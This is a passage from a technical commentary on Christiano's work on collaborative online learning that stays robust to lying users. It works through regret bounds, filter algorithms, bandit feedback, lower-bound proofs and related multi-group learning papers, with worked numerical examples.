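A simple calculation explains that unit. Suppose a liar makes the expert look steadily worse than the learner. As G rises from 0 to 2/η, participation falls linearly from 1 to 0, so the expert absorbs half of those losses on average, or 1/η in total. With 1/η at about 45, as before, reducing participation to 0 takes a total excess loss of 89, or at least 90 decisions if each adds no more than 1. A user with only 100 decisions barely reaches that point, so the protection takes effect slowly.

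The weak filter is only weakly competitive because its participation moves in equal steps at every level. Noise in an outside user's reports can easily wake an expert that was asleep. In the prior filter, by contrast, changes become very small as participation approaches 0. (The dissertation's lemma on the weak filter prints the strong error term, but the proof supports only the weak one, which is also what Christiano claims for it in the following line.)

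The table compares the resulting bounds per member of H for 1,000 users, 100 experts and 100 decisions per user. It uses 2√(T*(ln M + R(H))) as the total bound, ignoring other constants, and sets θ to the true share of users in H. A user who learns alone has a bound of 43.

| Users outside H | Weak filter | Prior filter | Pooled learner that knows H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
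| 200 | 11 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 28 | 24 | 1.9 |
| 900 | 190 | 36 | 4.3 |

The weak filter is better while outside users make up less than about 40% of the total. Beyond that, the advantage of counting only H's rounds outweighs the weak filter's smaller penalty. With 900 outside users, the weak filter's bound exceeds 100, the most a member of H could lose. Even with ten liars, the honest users' bound is well above that of a pooled learner given a list of names. The two bounds would be equal only if H contained everyone.

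### The price per honest user

With m = αN outside users and T = nN rounds, the weak filter's extra regret is of order

√(Tm) = √(nN × αN) = N√(αn).

This total comes to √(αn)/(1 − α) for each of the (1 − α)N honest users. When α is small, that is about √(αn) per user, or √(α/n) per decision. The amount doesn't depend on the number of users, so a larger market gives no extra protection if the share of liars stays the same.

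The step size that gives this bound is η = √(m/T), and a real service would have to guess m. A moderate error raises the bound only a little. If the designer expects four times as many liars as there are, η is twice as large as it should be and the bound rises by 25%.

Christiano does not prove that the rate √(αn) is necessary. The 2016 paper argues informally that its bound is the best possible when H is a small share β of the users. Suppose the users form 1/β equal clusters with unrelated tastes. Even if a new user knew everyone else's cluster, they would still have to find their own. This is a learning problem with 1/β options and a regret of about √(n ln(1/β)). For ten clusters and 100 decisions, 2√(n ln 10) is about 30, close to the 36 in the last row of the table. The argument doesn't apply to a market with 5% liars, where nearly everyone is in the same cluster.

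*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a more closely related lower bound, for a learner that sees a batch of independent samples and must then produce one predictor that does well on every group. The bound depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a collection of sets or rules is. If the groups have VC dimension d_G and the rules have VC dimension d_H, then under mild conditions any learner needs at least order (d_G + d_H)/ε² samples to keep its excess loss on every group below ε, where each group's excess is weighted by its share of the population.

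The collection of all subsets of N users has VC dimension N and meets those conditions. The class of rules needs only two members, "A for everyone" and "B for everyone". With T samples, ε therefore can't be much smaller than √(N/T), which corresponds to a total excess of order √(TN) over T decisions. That matches the basic bound of the 2016 paper, so the bound's dependence on N is probably unavoidable if the guarantee must be equally good for all groups. This doesn't determine the smallest excess achievable for a group that leaves out only a few users. The theorem also concerns learning from a batch in which every label is genuine.

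### Honest users with several tastes

Because the bound holds for every group, it also covers honest users who disagree. Divide H into k groups, each with its own best expert. Applying the guarantee to each group and adding up, Christiano gets total regret of order

√(T(k log M + N log k)),

apart from the √(T log log T) term. The part with k log M pays for k separate searches for a good expert, and the part with N log k pays for each user to find the right group among k. For 1,000 users with four tastes, 100 decisions each and 100 experts, the bound is about 24 per user. This is roughly half the bound for learning alone, and the learner needs neither the groups nor their number. As k approaches M, the cost of placing each user approaches the cost of learning alone, and pooling no longer helps.

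### Regret for many groups at once

Research on fairness has led to almost the same mathematics, although it doesn't involve false reports. A medical model that predicts well on average may predict badly for older patients or for patients at one clinic. In *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024) define a group as any subset of the possible contexts and aim for low regret on all groups in a collection simultaneously. Since the context can include the user's name, an honest set is a group in this sense.

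Groups usually overlap, so a separate algorithm for each group would give conflicting advice to someone who belongs to two. This can be avoided by dividing the population into cells whose members belong to exactly the same groups, and learning separately in each cell. Sun and colleagues prove that this method does badly when there are many groups. If every subset of users is a group, each cell holds a single user, and the method learns about each user only from that user's own data.

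Blum and Lykouris (2020) instead use specialists, one for each pair of a group and a rule. This is again the construction with a copy for every subset. Regret grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and Sun and colleagues show that this dependence can't be improved in general. They also find that specialists whose regret depends on the variance of the losses can learn much faster on some groups. On a group where the best rule beats every different rule by a clear margin in each cell, average excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is now the number of samples. Nobody has to identify these groups in advance.

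A direct implementation takes time and memory proportional to the number of pairs. Recent work tries to avoid this with an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes weighted data and returns the best-fitting rule in a class. In practice, ordinary training methods serve as the oracle. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023) needs an oracle only for the rules but still has to list the groups, so it is efficient for a polynomial number of groups but not for all 2^N subsets of users.

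Deng and colleagues avoid listing either, using an oracle that searches over groups and rules jointly. Their main algorithm treats learning as a game. One player looks for a pair in which the rule would have beaten the learner on the group, and the learner answers by solving a small linear program. An efficient algorithm of this general kind can't succeed against an unrestricted adversary, so they limit how the contexts arise:

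- If contexts and outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.
- If an adversary chooses the outcomes but must draw contexts from distributions that are not too concentrated, regret is Õ(√(dT/σ)). Here d bounds the VC dimension of both classes, and σ runs from near 0 for an almost free adversary to 1 for independent draws.
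- If the adversary has to reveal the set of possible contexts in advance, regret on a group again grows with the square root of the group's own number of rounds.

The √(dT/σ) bound also requires many fresh samples each round from a known reference distribution. Okoroafor removes that requirement for independent inputs by adding random noise to past observations. Regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for all groups at once with high probability, whereas Deng and colleagues bound each group's regret only in expectation. Converting the method to batch learning gives the optimal number of samples with a polynomial number of oracle calls.

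Okoroafor's joint oracle can be hard to build. He proves that searching over pairs of groups and rules can be NP-hard even when searching over groups alone and rules alone takes linear time. If each input belongs to at most k groups and the learner can list them, the learner needs only an oracle for the rules, which it calls at most 2k/ε times. But if every subset of 1,000 users is a group, each user belongs to 2^999 groups, too many to list.

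Christiano's algorithm can handle all those subsets, even when an adversary chooses both the users and the losses, because the collection of subsets has a simple structure. For a given expert, the subset on which it most outperformed the learner is the set of users for whom its total excess loss is negative. A filter can therefore handle each user separately instead of searching over subsets. However, the algorithm lists all M experts, so it would be impractical if they were, say, all possible decision trees.

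Each round requires only M filter updates, all for the current user. Memory is the bigger problem, because the learner stores a number for every expert-user pair. That is 100,000 numbers in the running example, but 10 billion for 100 million users. The 2016 paper leaves open whether storage of order M + N would be enough.

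## Contextual bandits with untrusted users

The filters described so far learn from the loss of every expert in every round. A marketplace that recommends one merchant per search observes only that merchant's loss, so it has to estimate the others. Exp4's inverse-probability estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be many times larger than any real loss.

Suppose the learner recommends merchant A with probability 0.05, and a customer would lose 0.8 there. The estimated loss for A is 16 in one round out of 20 on average, and 0 in the others. A customer with 100 decisions tries A about five times, and whether the filter for "choose A" keeps advising this customer depends on those five results. The average squared estimate is 12.8, compared with 0.64 for the true loss, and the error term in the filter guarantee grows with the squared estimate.

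Christiano adapts the algorithm to this setting by capping the estimates and compensating experts for the noise in their estimates. All losses lie between 0 and 1.

### The effective number of actions

The new regret bound depends on a number S, the effective number of actions. For each action, take the highest probability that any expert gives it, and add these up over all the actions. S is an upper bound on that sum in every round. (The dissertation defines it only implicitly, through a step in a proof.)

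The sum S is 1 if all experts give the same advice. It is 2 if each expert names a single merchant and they name two in total, even if the market has thousands of merchants. With 11 actions, S is at most 2 if every expert gives the same action a probability of at least 0.9, because each of the other ten actions then adds at most 0.1. S never exceeds the number of actions K, and it equals K when every action gets probability 1 from some expert.

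### One round of the algorithm

Write q^x(a) for the probability that expert x gives to action a.

1. The learner sees the user's name and every expert's advice.
2. Each expert's filter outputs a participation level z(x) for this user.
3. The learner multiplies each expert's weight by z(x) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Call these shares p(x).
4. It averages the advice to get the probability of each action, q(a) = Σ p(x) q^x(a).
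5. It draws an action a from q, and the user reports the loss ℓ(a).
6. For every expert, it computes a relative loss estimate, r(x) = (q^x(a)/q(a) − 1) × ℓ(a).
7. It caps this estimate at 1/η, where η is the step size, and gives the capped value r̃(x) to the expert's filter as the loss of "advise".
8. It updates the shared weights with the charge r(x) − η r(x) r̃(x) for each expert. As before, an expert pays this charge in proportion to its participation and the learner's average charge for the rest.

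In step 6, the ratio q^x(a)/q(a) gives the usual inverse-probability estimate of the expert's loss, and the −1 subtracts the learner's own loss. The average of these relative estimates over the experts, weighted by their shares p(x), is 0 in every round, whichever action the learner draws.

In an example with the customer above, merchant B is the only alternative, and the two experts, "choose A" and "choose B", have shares of 0.05 and 0.95. The learner draws A, and the customer reports 0.8. The estimate for "choose A" is (20 − 1) × 0.8 = 15.2, and the estimate for "choose B" is −0.8. The average weighted by share is 0.05 × 15.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.

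With η = 0.0326, which suits the running example below, the cap is about 31, so it doesn't affect the 15.2. The filter for "choose A" multiplies its odds of "advise" for this customer by e^(−0.0326 × 15.2), or about 0.61. Because of the cap, no single report can divide these odds by more than e ≈ 2.7.

In the shared weights, the correction for "choose A" is 0.0326 × 15.2² ≈ 7.5, which leaves a charge of about 7.7. This is close to the highest possible charge, 1/(4η), so one false report can reduce an expert's shared weight by at most about a quarter. Larger estimates lead to smaller charges, and an estimate at or above the cap gives a charge of 0. Reducing the charge for the largest estimates is reasonable because they arise only for actions that the learner rarely takes, where one report is weak evidence. The filter still records the capped loss for the user who reported it.

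### What the correction pays for

The guarantee for a strongly competitive filter includes an error term that sums η z(x) r̃(x)² over the rounds. With visible losses, each r̃(x)² is at most a small constant. With bandit feedback, its size depends on how often the learner picks what expert x recommends. If x always recommends a merchant that the learner picks with probability 0.01, its squared estimates can average close to 100. The best expert for the honest users may well be in this position early on or after a run of false reports.

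The average over all experts, weighted by their shares, is much smaller. For one round it is at most

Σ_x p(x) Σ_a (q^x(a) − q(a))² / q(a) = Σ_a Σ_x p(x) q^x(a)² / q(a) − 1 ≤ Σ_a max_x q^x(a) − 1 ≤ S − 1.

An expert's estimates can be very noisy only if the expert has little influence on q, so noisy experts have little weight in the average. With S = 2, the average is at most 1, even when one expert's own figure is near 100.

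The correction uses this difference by reducing the loss assigned to each expert in proportion to that expert's own noise. This raises the expert's weight just enough to offset the filter's error. It also adds the average correction, at most η(S − 1) per round, to the learner's loss bound. Christiano describes this as splitting the added loss among all experts instead of concentrating it on those whose recommendations have high variance.

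### Proof of the regret bound

Let x be the best expert for a fixed group H. Averaged over the learner's draw, r_t(x) equals the expert's expected loss minus the learner's, so the expected regret of H is the expectation of −Σ r_t(x) over H's rounds. Let v_t(x) = r_t(x) r̃_t(x) be the squared estimate with one factor capped.

The filter guarantee, applied to the capped estimates, gives

−Σ over H's rounds of r_t(x) ≤ −Σ z_t(x) r_t(x) + η Σ z_t(x) v_t(x) + R(H)/η.

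Here R(H) is again the filter cost. The cap disappears from the main terms because, when it applies, η r̃ = 1 and so r − r̃ = η r̃ (r − r̃). This means that r − r̃, the part of the estimate that the filter does not receive, is exactly what v adds to the error term.

For the shared weights, the usual argument for specialists gives

−Σ z_t(x) r_t(x) + η Σ z_t(x) v_t(x) ≤ 5ηST + (ln M)/η.

One ηST on the right pays for the average correction. The other four cover the noise in the charges themselves, whose average square is at most 4S. The left side of this inequality also appears on the right of the filter inequality, and substituting gives

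Regret(H) ≤ 5ηST + (ln M + R(H))/η.

Christiano states the result without the constant, as O(ηST + (ln M + R(H))/η). The step size η = √((ln M + R(H))/(ST)) balances the two terms and gives regret of order

√(ST(ln M + R(H))).

A pooled learner given H has regret of order √(S T_H ln M), where T_H is the number of rounds that belong to H. The robust learner's regret is larger because it includes the extra R(H) and depends on all users' rounds instead of only H's.

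### Pooled, robust and solitary learning compared

In an example with 1,000 users, 50 are outside H and each user makes 100 decisions. S is 2, and there are a million rules, so ln M is 13.8. The rules could include "always choose A" and many that depend on the product, the price or the time of day. If the prior filter's starting probability of "advise" is θ = 0.95, R(H) is about 199.

The table gives bounds on regret per honest user, with all constants set to 1, except in the last column. That column gives the actual loss in the earlier two-merchant example, where a learner that trusts everyone loses 0.05 per decision once it has settled on the wrong merchant.

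| Decisions per user | Pooled learner that knows H | Robust learner | User alone | Misled learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 53 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 22 | 166 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 69 | 526 | 500 |

(Divided among all 1,000 users instead of the 950 honest ones, the robust learner's figures are 6.5, 21 and 65.)

At 100 decisions, the robust bound is about four times the pooled bound and an eighth of the bound for a user learning alone. But it is no better than the misled learner's loss, which is only 5 (100 decisions at 0.05 each). The robust bound falls below that learner's loss after about 190 decisions per user. Including the factor of 5 from the proof makes the robust figures about 4.5 times as large (31, 97 and 307), and the bound then falls below the misled learner's loss only after about 3,800 decisions per user. However, the robust bound covers every possible attack,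 while the misled learner's loss comes from one mild attack.

Going from 100 rules to a million raises the robust learner's bound by only about 2%, because R(H) is much larger than ln M, while the pooled learner's bound rises by 73%. But a large collection of rules is computationally demanding, since a million rules and 1,000 users require a billion stored numbers.

The choice of θ isn't critical either. At 100 decisions, the robust bound is 7.1 for θ = 0.9, 7.5 for θ = 0.99 and 12.5 for θ = 0.5.

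The bound is weaker for small groups. If θ matches the group's share of users, the bound improves on learning alone only for groups with more than about 19% of all users. For a group of five users who share a distinct taste, the bound would be 332 per member even if R(H) were zero, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 100 each.

### Why the weak filter fails here

Christiano's theorem is stated with the weakly competitive condition, but the proof needs the strong one, as a remark after the theorem confirms. The weak condition counts squared errors even in rounds when the expert is asleep. The correction to the shared weights can't compensate for those errors, because an expert receives the correction only in proportion to its participation.

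This makes the weak guarantee useless under bandit feedback. Suppose a sleeping expert recommends an action with loss 1, and the learner takes that action with probability η. The expert's capped squared estimate then averages about 1/η, so the error term grows by about η × 1/η = 1 per round, which is the most a user can lose in a round. With visible losses, the same term grows by at most a constant times η per round.

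The restriction makes the bound looser. With 50 outside users, the weak filter's R(H) is 50 instead of 199. If the theorem allowed this filter, the bound at 100 decisions would be 3.8 per honest user instead of 6.9.

It also means known relationships between users don't yet help in contextual bandits. The filter that uses them, described in a later section, is only weakly competitive. Christiano lists a strongly competitive version as an open problem and sees no statistical obstacle, so the difficulty is finding one that runs efficiently.

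### Liars who make millions of searches

In the conclusion, Christiano claims that the algorithms are as statistically efficient as traditional ones when no users are malicious, and that how much efficiency they lose otherwise depends on the number of malicious users, not on the amount of malicious data.

With a suitable θ, the robust bound is nearly as low as the pooled bound when all 1,000 users are honest. At 100 decisions, the pooled bound is 1.66 per user, and the robust bound is 3.6 with θ = 0.95 but 1.72 with θ = 0.999. If some users lie, the higher θ gives a larger bound than the lower one does, 8.9 per honest user with 50 liars.

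The second half holds with visible losses and the prior filter, whose bound counts only H's rounds. The bandit bound counts all T rounds, and liars can add as many as they like. Suppose each of the 50 makes 10,000 searches while honest users still make 100. T rises from 100,000 to 595,000. If the designer foresaw this and adjusted η, the bound rises from 6.9 to 17 per honest user. If η stays at 0.0326, every extra round adds ηS/2 ≈ 0.033 to the bound for the whole group, and the result is about 24. (The factor of 1/2 keeps the figures comparable with the table, because √(ST(ln M + R(H))) is half of ηST + (ln M + R(H))/η at the best η.)

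With η still at 0.0326, the guarantee is no better than learning alone once each liar has made about 27,000 searches. A script that makes one search per second reaches that number in under eight hours. The guarantee is an upper bound, so a flood of searches may do less harm than this, but the theorem no longer rules out this much.

The dependence on T arises because the learner multiplies each shared weight by e^(−η × charge). When noisy charges average 0, this factor averages slightly more than 1, so the total weight of the awake experts slowly grows. In a liar's rounds, the honest users' best expert is mostly asleep, so its weight stays the same while the other experts' weights grow.

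A service could prevent this with a quota. For example, after a user's first 100 rounds, it could stop using that user's reports to update the shared weights and filters, and handle later searches with a separate learner used only for that user. T for the shared system then can't exceed 100,000, and honest users who stay within the quota lose nothing.

Changing the algorithm also seems to work. If the learner multiplies each weight by 1 − η × (charge minus average charge), as in the specialist rule from the last section, the total weight stays constant. Noise then reduces only the weights of awake experts, and a larger variance correction can offset this reduction. A participation fee of order ηS, like the fee of 8η that Christiano uses when all losses are visible, keeps an expert from participating too much outside H. With these changes, the two inequalities above give a constant times ηST_H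 in place of ηST. The dissertation doesn't include this version, but if it is correct, the closing claim would be true for contextual bandits too.

### No step size suits every group

Even a bound in T_H would leave all groups with the same η, which can't be ideal for both a group of 950 users and a group of five. A learner can avoid this compromise when losses are visible. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) gives every group g regret of order √(T(g) log N) on its own T(g) rounds, where N is here the number of experts, and regret of order √(T log N) overall. A designer can also add specialists for a new group partway through without weakening the guarantees for the others.

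*Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) proves that bandit feedback rules out this combination for a learner whose actions are available only in some rounds. If the learner's regret against every action has the best possible order, √(TA), where A is the largest number of actions available at once, then for some sequence of rounds its regret against some action grows linearly in the number of rounds in which that action is available. This happens even if only two actions are ever available together, though the total number of actions has to grow with T.

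In rough outline, the construction has one default action that is always available and always has a loss of 0.5. Over a million rounds, 4,000 newcomers arrive one after another and stay for 250 rounds each. Each newcomer also has a private alternative with a loss of 1. Each trial of an alternative adds 0.5 to the learner's regret against the default, so a learner whose regret is at most √T = 1,000 can make at most 2,000 trials, or half a trial per newcomer on average. For at least one newcomer, then, the probability of no trial is at least 1/2. Now suppose this newcomer's alternative has a loss of 0 instead. The learner's data are the same until the first trial, so with probability at least 1/2 it never tries the alternative and the newcomer's regret is 125, the maximum. The newcomer's expected regret is therefore at least 62.5.

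The robust learner avoids this only by accepting higher regret across the whole population. With θ = 0.95 and a million rules, its total regret bound for these 4,000 users is about 21,000, or five per user, which is enough to try each newcomer's alternative several times. A value of θ closer to 1 lowers this bound but also reduces the number of trials that newcomers can count on.

### Groups chosen after the fact

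Christiano's bandit guarantee doesn't cover groups picked afterwards because their members were unlucky, but the guarantee for Nguyen and Mehta's algorithm, SE-EXP4, can. SE-EXP4 extends Exp4 to experts that are sometimes asleep. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against all M experts at once is of order √(TK ln(M/δ)).

SE-EXP4 limits the noise by adding a small number γ to the probability in the denominator of each loss estimate. The estimates are then slightly too low on average but never exceed 1/γ. The algorithm also lowers the weights of experts that, while awake, often recommended actions the learner seldom chose.

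To protect unknown groups, give SE-EXP4 a copy of each expert for every subset of the N users, as in the exponential construction of the last section. The bound becomes

√(TK(ln M + N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)))

for all groups simultaneously. In the running example, with K = 2 and δ = 0.01, that is about 12.6 per honest user at 100 decisions, again with constants set to 1. The product shortcut still works, because each copy's weight is again a product of factors for individual users.

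This improves the probability statement but not the other limitations. The bound still counts all rounds, it depends on K instead of S, and the shortcut still can't use known relationships.

Nguyen and Mehta also study actions that are partly awake, at a level between 0 and 1 like a filter's output. The regret bound then depends on the sum of these levels over all actions and rounds, so rounds in which few actions take part add less to it. This would help only a little against the 50 liars, because their reports put "choose A" to sleep but keep "choose B" fully awake. Each extra round therefore still counts as one awake action instead of two.

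### Outside checks and shared preferences

Some later work gets better results by giving the learner more information. In a simulation in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026), only 20% of the evaluators who supply feedback are honest. Another 50% are sycophants, and 30% lie in some contexts and tell the truth in others. Taking the median opinion does worse than naively applying LinUCB, a standard contextual bandit algorithm, because the median is false. The proposed method, CESA-LinUCB, learns how much to trust each evaluator in each context, and its regret levels off near 100.

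The method relies on audits, which give the learner a trusted signal in a small share of rounds. Performance improves sharply as this share rises to about 5% and only slowly after that. Sycophants get very little weight because their reports don't correlate with the audits, while part-time liars keep an intermediate weight that changes with the context. A marketplace could run these audits by buying from its own merchants, at a cost.

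Christiano's guarantee also holds without audits when most users lie, but the bound is then only slightly lower than for a user learning alone. With 80% of users outside H, θ = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, the bound at 100 decisions is 51 per honest user, compared with 53 for a user alone.

Another approach is to assume that honest users have similar preferences, which the robust learner above does not assume. *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* (2022) notes that large recommenders succeed by exploiting preferences that many users share, and treats users as related learning tasks, some of them adversarial.

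## Why pooling cannot help in the worst case when there are many actions

The robust learner's bound for contextual bandits grows with √S, where S is the effective number of actions. With two merchants this factor hardly matters, but with hundreds it can cancel everything that users gain by pooling their data. In the extreme case, an ordinary bandit problem with no contexts, every expert is a rule of the form "always choose action a", and S is the number of actions.

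If the group H leaves out a fixed share of the N users, the robust learner's bound in this problem is of order √(TSN). This is no better than the trivial bound of T until each user has made about S decisions, and it is also no better than learning alone. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a single learner making n decisions has regret of order √(nS), up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can improve on √(nS) in the worst case. The total for N separate learners, each making n = T/N decisions, is N√(nS) = √(TSN).

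Christiano proves that this weakness is not a fault of his algorithm. Theorem 17 of the dissertation concerns N users, S actions and T = NS/2 rounds, so each user makes S/2 decisions. It shows how to set the losses so that, whatever algorithm the learner uses, there are a group H and an action a for which:

- action a has a loss of 0 in every round that belongs to H
- the learner's expected total loss on H is at least a fixed fraction of T.

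OPT(H) is therefore 0, and the regret of H is proportional to the number of rounds.

### The proof

**Setting the losses.** Before the first round, toss a fair coin for every pair of a user and an action, and write down 0 or 1. When the learner gives a user an action for the first time, the user's loss is the number on that pair's coin. If the learner ever gives the same user the same action again, the loss is 1. (The dissertation prints 0 for repeated actions, which contradicts its own proof. With 0, a learner could give each user one action over and over and lose only half a unit per user on average.)

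In each round the learner either picks an action that is new to the user or repeats one. A new action has an expected loss of 1/2, because nothing the learner has seen depends on this user's coin for that action. Other users' reports depend only on their own coins. A repeated action has a loss of 1. The learner therefore expects to lose at least 1/2 per round, or S/4 per user.

Each user tries at most S/2 different actions, so the learner tries at most NS/2 of the NS user-action pairs. That averages to at most N/2 users per action, so there is an action a that at most N/2 users have tried.

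At least N/2 users have never tried a. Nobody has seen their coins for a, so about half of those coins show 0. Let H be the group of these users whose coin shows 0, which is at least about a quarter of all users. Since none of them ever tried a, its loss for them stayed 0 in all of their rounds.

**Ruling out luck.** An average loss of S/4 per user doesn't quite finish the proof, because H depends on what happened, and its members might be the users with whom the learner was lucky. Christiano rules this out with a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of many coin tosses strays from its average. When S is large, nearly every user loses close to S/4 or more, so any quarter of the users does too. (The dissertation prints S/2 as the average at this point.)

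Multiplying N/4 users by S/4 each gives a regret of about NS/16, which is T/8.

With 1,000 users and 100 actions, each user makes 50 decisions, so T is 50,000. The learner tries at most 50,000 user-action pairs, an average of 500 per action, so there is some action that at least 500 users have never tried. For about 250 of them, that action would have had zero loss. Each of these 250 users instead loses about 25 over 50 rounds, for a total of about 6,250. Luck can't change this much. The standard deviation of a user's total loss is about 3.5, so even if the 500 users who never tried the action were the luckiest 500, they would still lose an average of about 22 each.

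The learner could do much better if it knew the group in advance. Suppose it knew which 250 users were in the group, and that one of the 100 actions would never cause any of them a loss. It could give them all the same action until one of them reported a loss, then move on to the next action. Its total loss would be at most 99, or about 0.4 per user.

### Honest users with different tastes

Every user in this construction reports the true loss, and the coins only make users differ from each other, so perfect lie detection would not change the result. The learner's difficulty is finding out which users' experience is relevant to which others. Liars could produce the same reports, but real differences between users are enough to cause this difficulty.

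The theorem relies on honest users having unrelated losses. *Optimal Algorithms for Latent Bandits with Cluster Structure* (Pal, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) proves that if users belong to a few hidden clusters, with identical average rewards within each cluster, regret can fall from order √(TSN) to about √(T(S + N)) under some further conditions. The next section covers such assumptions.

### Choosing the group beforehand

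In the proof, H depends on the learner's choices, but Christiano's upper bound for bandits covers only groups fixed in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this bound is tight, though a slightly modified argument does.

The losses stay the same, but an action a is now drawn at random before the first round, and H is the set of users whose coin for a shows 0. H is therefore fixed from the start and contains about half of all users. The learner's observations carry no information about which action was drawn, so in the example with 100 actions, the probability that a user has tried a before their k-th decision is at most (k − 1)/100. For each member of H, action a has loss 0 until that member tries it and loss 1 afterwards. Over 50 decisions, action a has an average total loss of at most about 12 per member, while the learner loses about 25. The regret is at least 12.5 per member,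 or 6,250 for the 500 members, the same total as before.

The after-the-fact choice therefore gives the theorem its neat benchmark of zero, but linear regret doesn't depend on it.

### Losses that react to the learner

The rule that repeated actions incur a loss of 1 is essential for groups this large. If each pair kept the loss given by its coin flip, the learner could try actions on each user until one had zero loss, then stay with it. The learner's total loss would average 1 per user instead of 25.

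The rule has some real counterparts. Few people want to watch the same film twice in a week, and a seller may treat new customers better than returning ones. But the rule makes the benchmark artificial. In the original proof, action a has zero loss for the members of H only because they never tried it. A member who had always chosen a would have lost 0 once and 1 in each of the other 49 rounds, nearly twice their loss under the learner. Regret is measured on the losses that occurred, as in the earlier case of the merchant whose quality slips once orders come in. The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in this sense, but not that the users missed a policy that would have served them better.

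Small groups can suffer a real loss without any such rule. Suppose each of 1,000 users has exactly one suitable action out of 100, drawn independently at random. That action always gives the user a loss of 0, and the other 99 always give a loss of 1. Users with the same suitable action form a group of about ten, and the benchmark for each group is zero. Because the draws are independent, other users' reports contain no information about which action suits a given user. The learner has to search separately for each user and makes 49.5 bad recommendations on average before finding the suitable action. If ten users knew that they shared a taste, they could divide the search and lose about five each.

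Here the losses never change and the groups exist from the start, but each group contains only about 1% of the users. Christiano's theorem does not settle the harder question of whether losses fixed in advance could prevent pooling from helping a group of half the users.

### How much a large majority can escape

Christiano concludes that there are essentially no robust collaborative algorithms for the ordinary bandit problem. This is true for groups with half the users or fewer, but too strong for large majorities, because the filter term R(H) in his upper bound is small when few users are outside H.

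The table shows the bound √(ST(ln S + R(H))), divided by the number of members, for 1,000 users, 100 actions and 1,000 decisions per user. Constants are set to 1, and the filter's starting probability θ is set to the true share of users in H. The corresponding bound for a user learning alone, √(nS ln S), is 679.

| Users outside H | Bound per member of H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 10 | 79 |
| 50 | 150 |
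| 200 | 281 |
| 500 | 528 |

A majority of 95% that is fixed in advance therefore gains from pooling, even with 100 actions. When half the users are outside H, most of that gain disappears, and the rest comes from a logarithmic factor that better single-user algorithms can avoid.

The bound also limits an adversary at the theorem's horizon of 50 decisions per user. With ten users outside H, the bound is about 18 per member, which rules out the loss of 25 per member in Christiano's construction. With 50 users outside H, the bound is about 34 and no longer rules out that loss.

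Some regret can remain even when H is a large majority. Suppose each coin shows 1 with probability 0.05 instead of 1/2, and again draw the action a in advance. H then contains about 95% of the users. With 10,000 actions and 500 decisions per user, the learner loses at least about 25 per member, compared with at most 12.5 for action a. The regret is therefore at least about 0.025 per decision, however many members H has. The upper bound gives no information in this example because it exceeds 500, the most a member could lose in total. The true regret for a 95% majority could therefore be anywhere from about 0.025 to nearly 1 per decision.

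### Longer horizons

The upper and lower bounds agree at T = NS/2. The upper bound of √(TSN) is then about 1.4T, which guarantees nothing, and the theorem shows that no useful guarantee is possible. The same proof works for shorter horizons, where even fewer users have tried the least popular action.

For longer horizons the theorem implies much less. An adversary could use the construction for the first 50 decisions and then set every loss to 0, which keeps the regret at 6,250, while √(TSN) grows to about 707,000 after 5,000 decisions per user. In the 2016 paper, Christiano wrote that he expected regret of at least order √(TSN) without extra statistical assumptions, but he gave no proof. The dissertation describes its results as optimal in the worst case, but the theorem supports this at only one horizon.

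The conjectured rate is correct for a more demanding benchmark, in which every user may have a different best action. The learner then faces N separate bandit problems, and its regret over n decisions in each is at least order √(nS). *Periodic Bandits and Wireless Network Selection* (2019) uses this idea to prove a lower bound when rounds fall into several classes, each with its own best action. It assigns each class a separate adversary whose choices do not depend on what the learner does. With one class per user, the lower bounds add up to order √(TSN), provided each user makes at least about 0.87S decisions.

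*Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) obtains the same rate for a single learner whose benchmark may switch actions a limited number of times. If users arrive one after another and each makes all their decisions before the next arrives, each user corresponds to a stretch between switches. For N stretches and S actions, regret is at least of order √(TSN), even when only two actions have a non-zero loss in any round. But this benchmark may use a different action in each stretch, whereas H must share one.

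A benchmark that keeps returning to a few actions resembles a group with shared tastes, and Zheng and colleagues study this case too. Their algorithm is almost the same as Christiano's, except that each action's filter learns about periods of time instead of users. When all losses are visible, returning to a familiar action adds little regret. If the benchmark uses k of the S actions over N stretches of time, regret is of order √(T(N ln T + k ln S)), so the ln S term for finding a good action is multiplied by k instead of N. With bandit feedback, the known methods give √(TS(N ln T + k ln S)). Remembering good actions hardly helps here because N is still multiplied by S.

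Sparse losses, where only a few actions have a non-zero loss in each round, are an exception. If k is constant, Zheng and colleagues achieve regret of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3) + S³ ln T. With T^0.7 stretches and T^0.3 actions, this bound grows like T^0.9 ln T, while the usual bound is linear in T. A benchmark restricted to a few actions can thus be strictly easier to compete with. The exception does not apply to Christiano's construction, because about half of the actions have a loss of 1 in every round.

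A noisier version of his construction seems to support the conjecture for a single shared action as well:

1. Give each pair of a user and an action a hidden bias, so that its loss is 1 with probability either 1/2 − ε or 1/2 + ε.
2. After the user has tried the action w times, set this probability to 1/2 + ε for good. Choose w to be a small fraction of 1/ε², so that w tries reveal little about the bias.
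3. Draw an action a in advance, and let H be the users for whom it has the lower probability.

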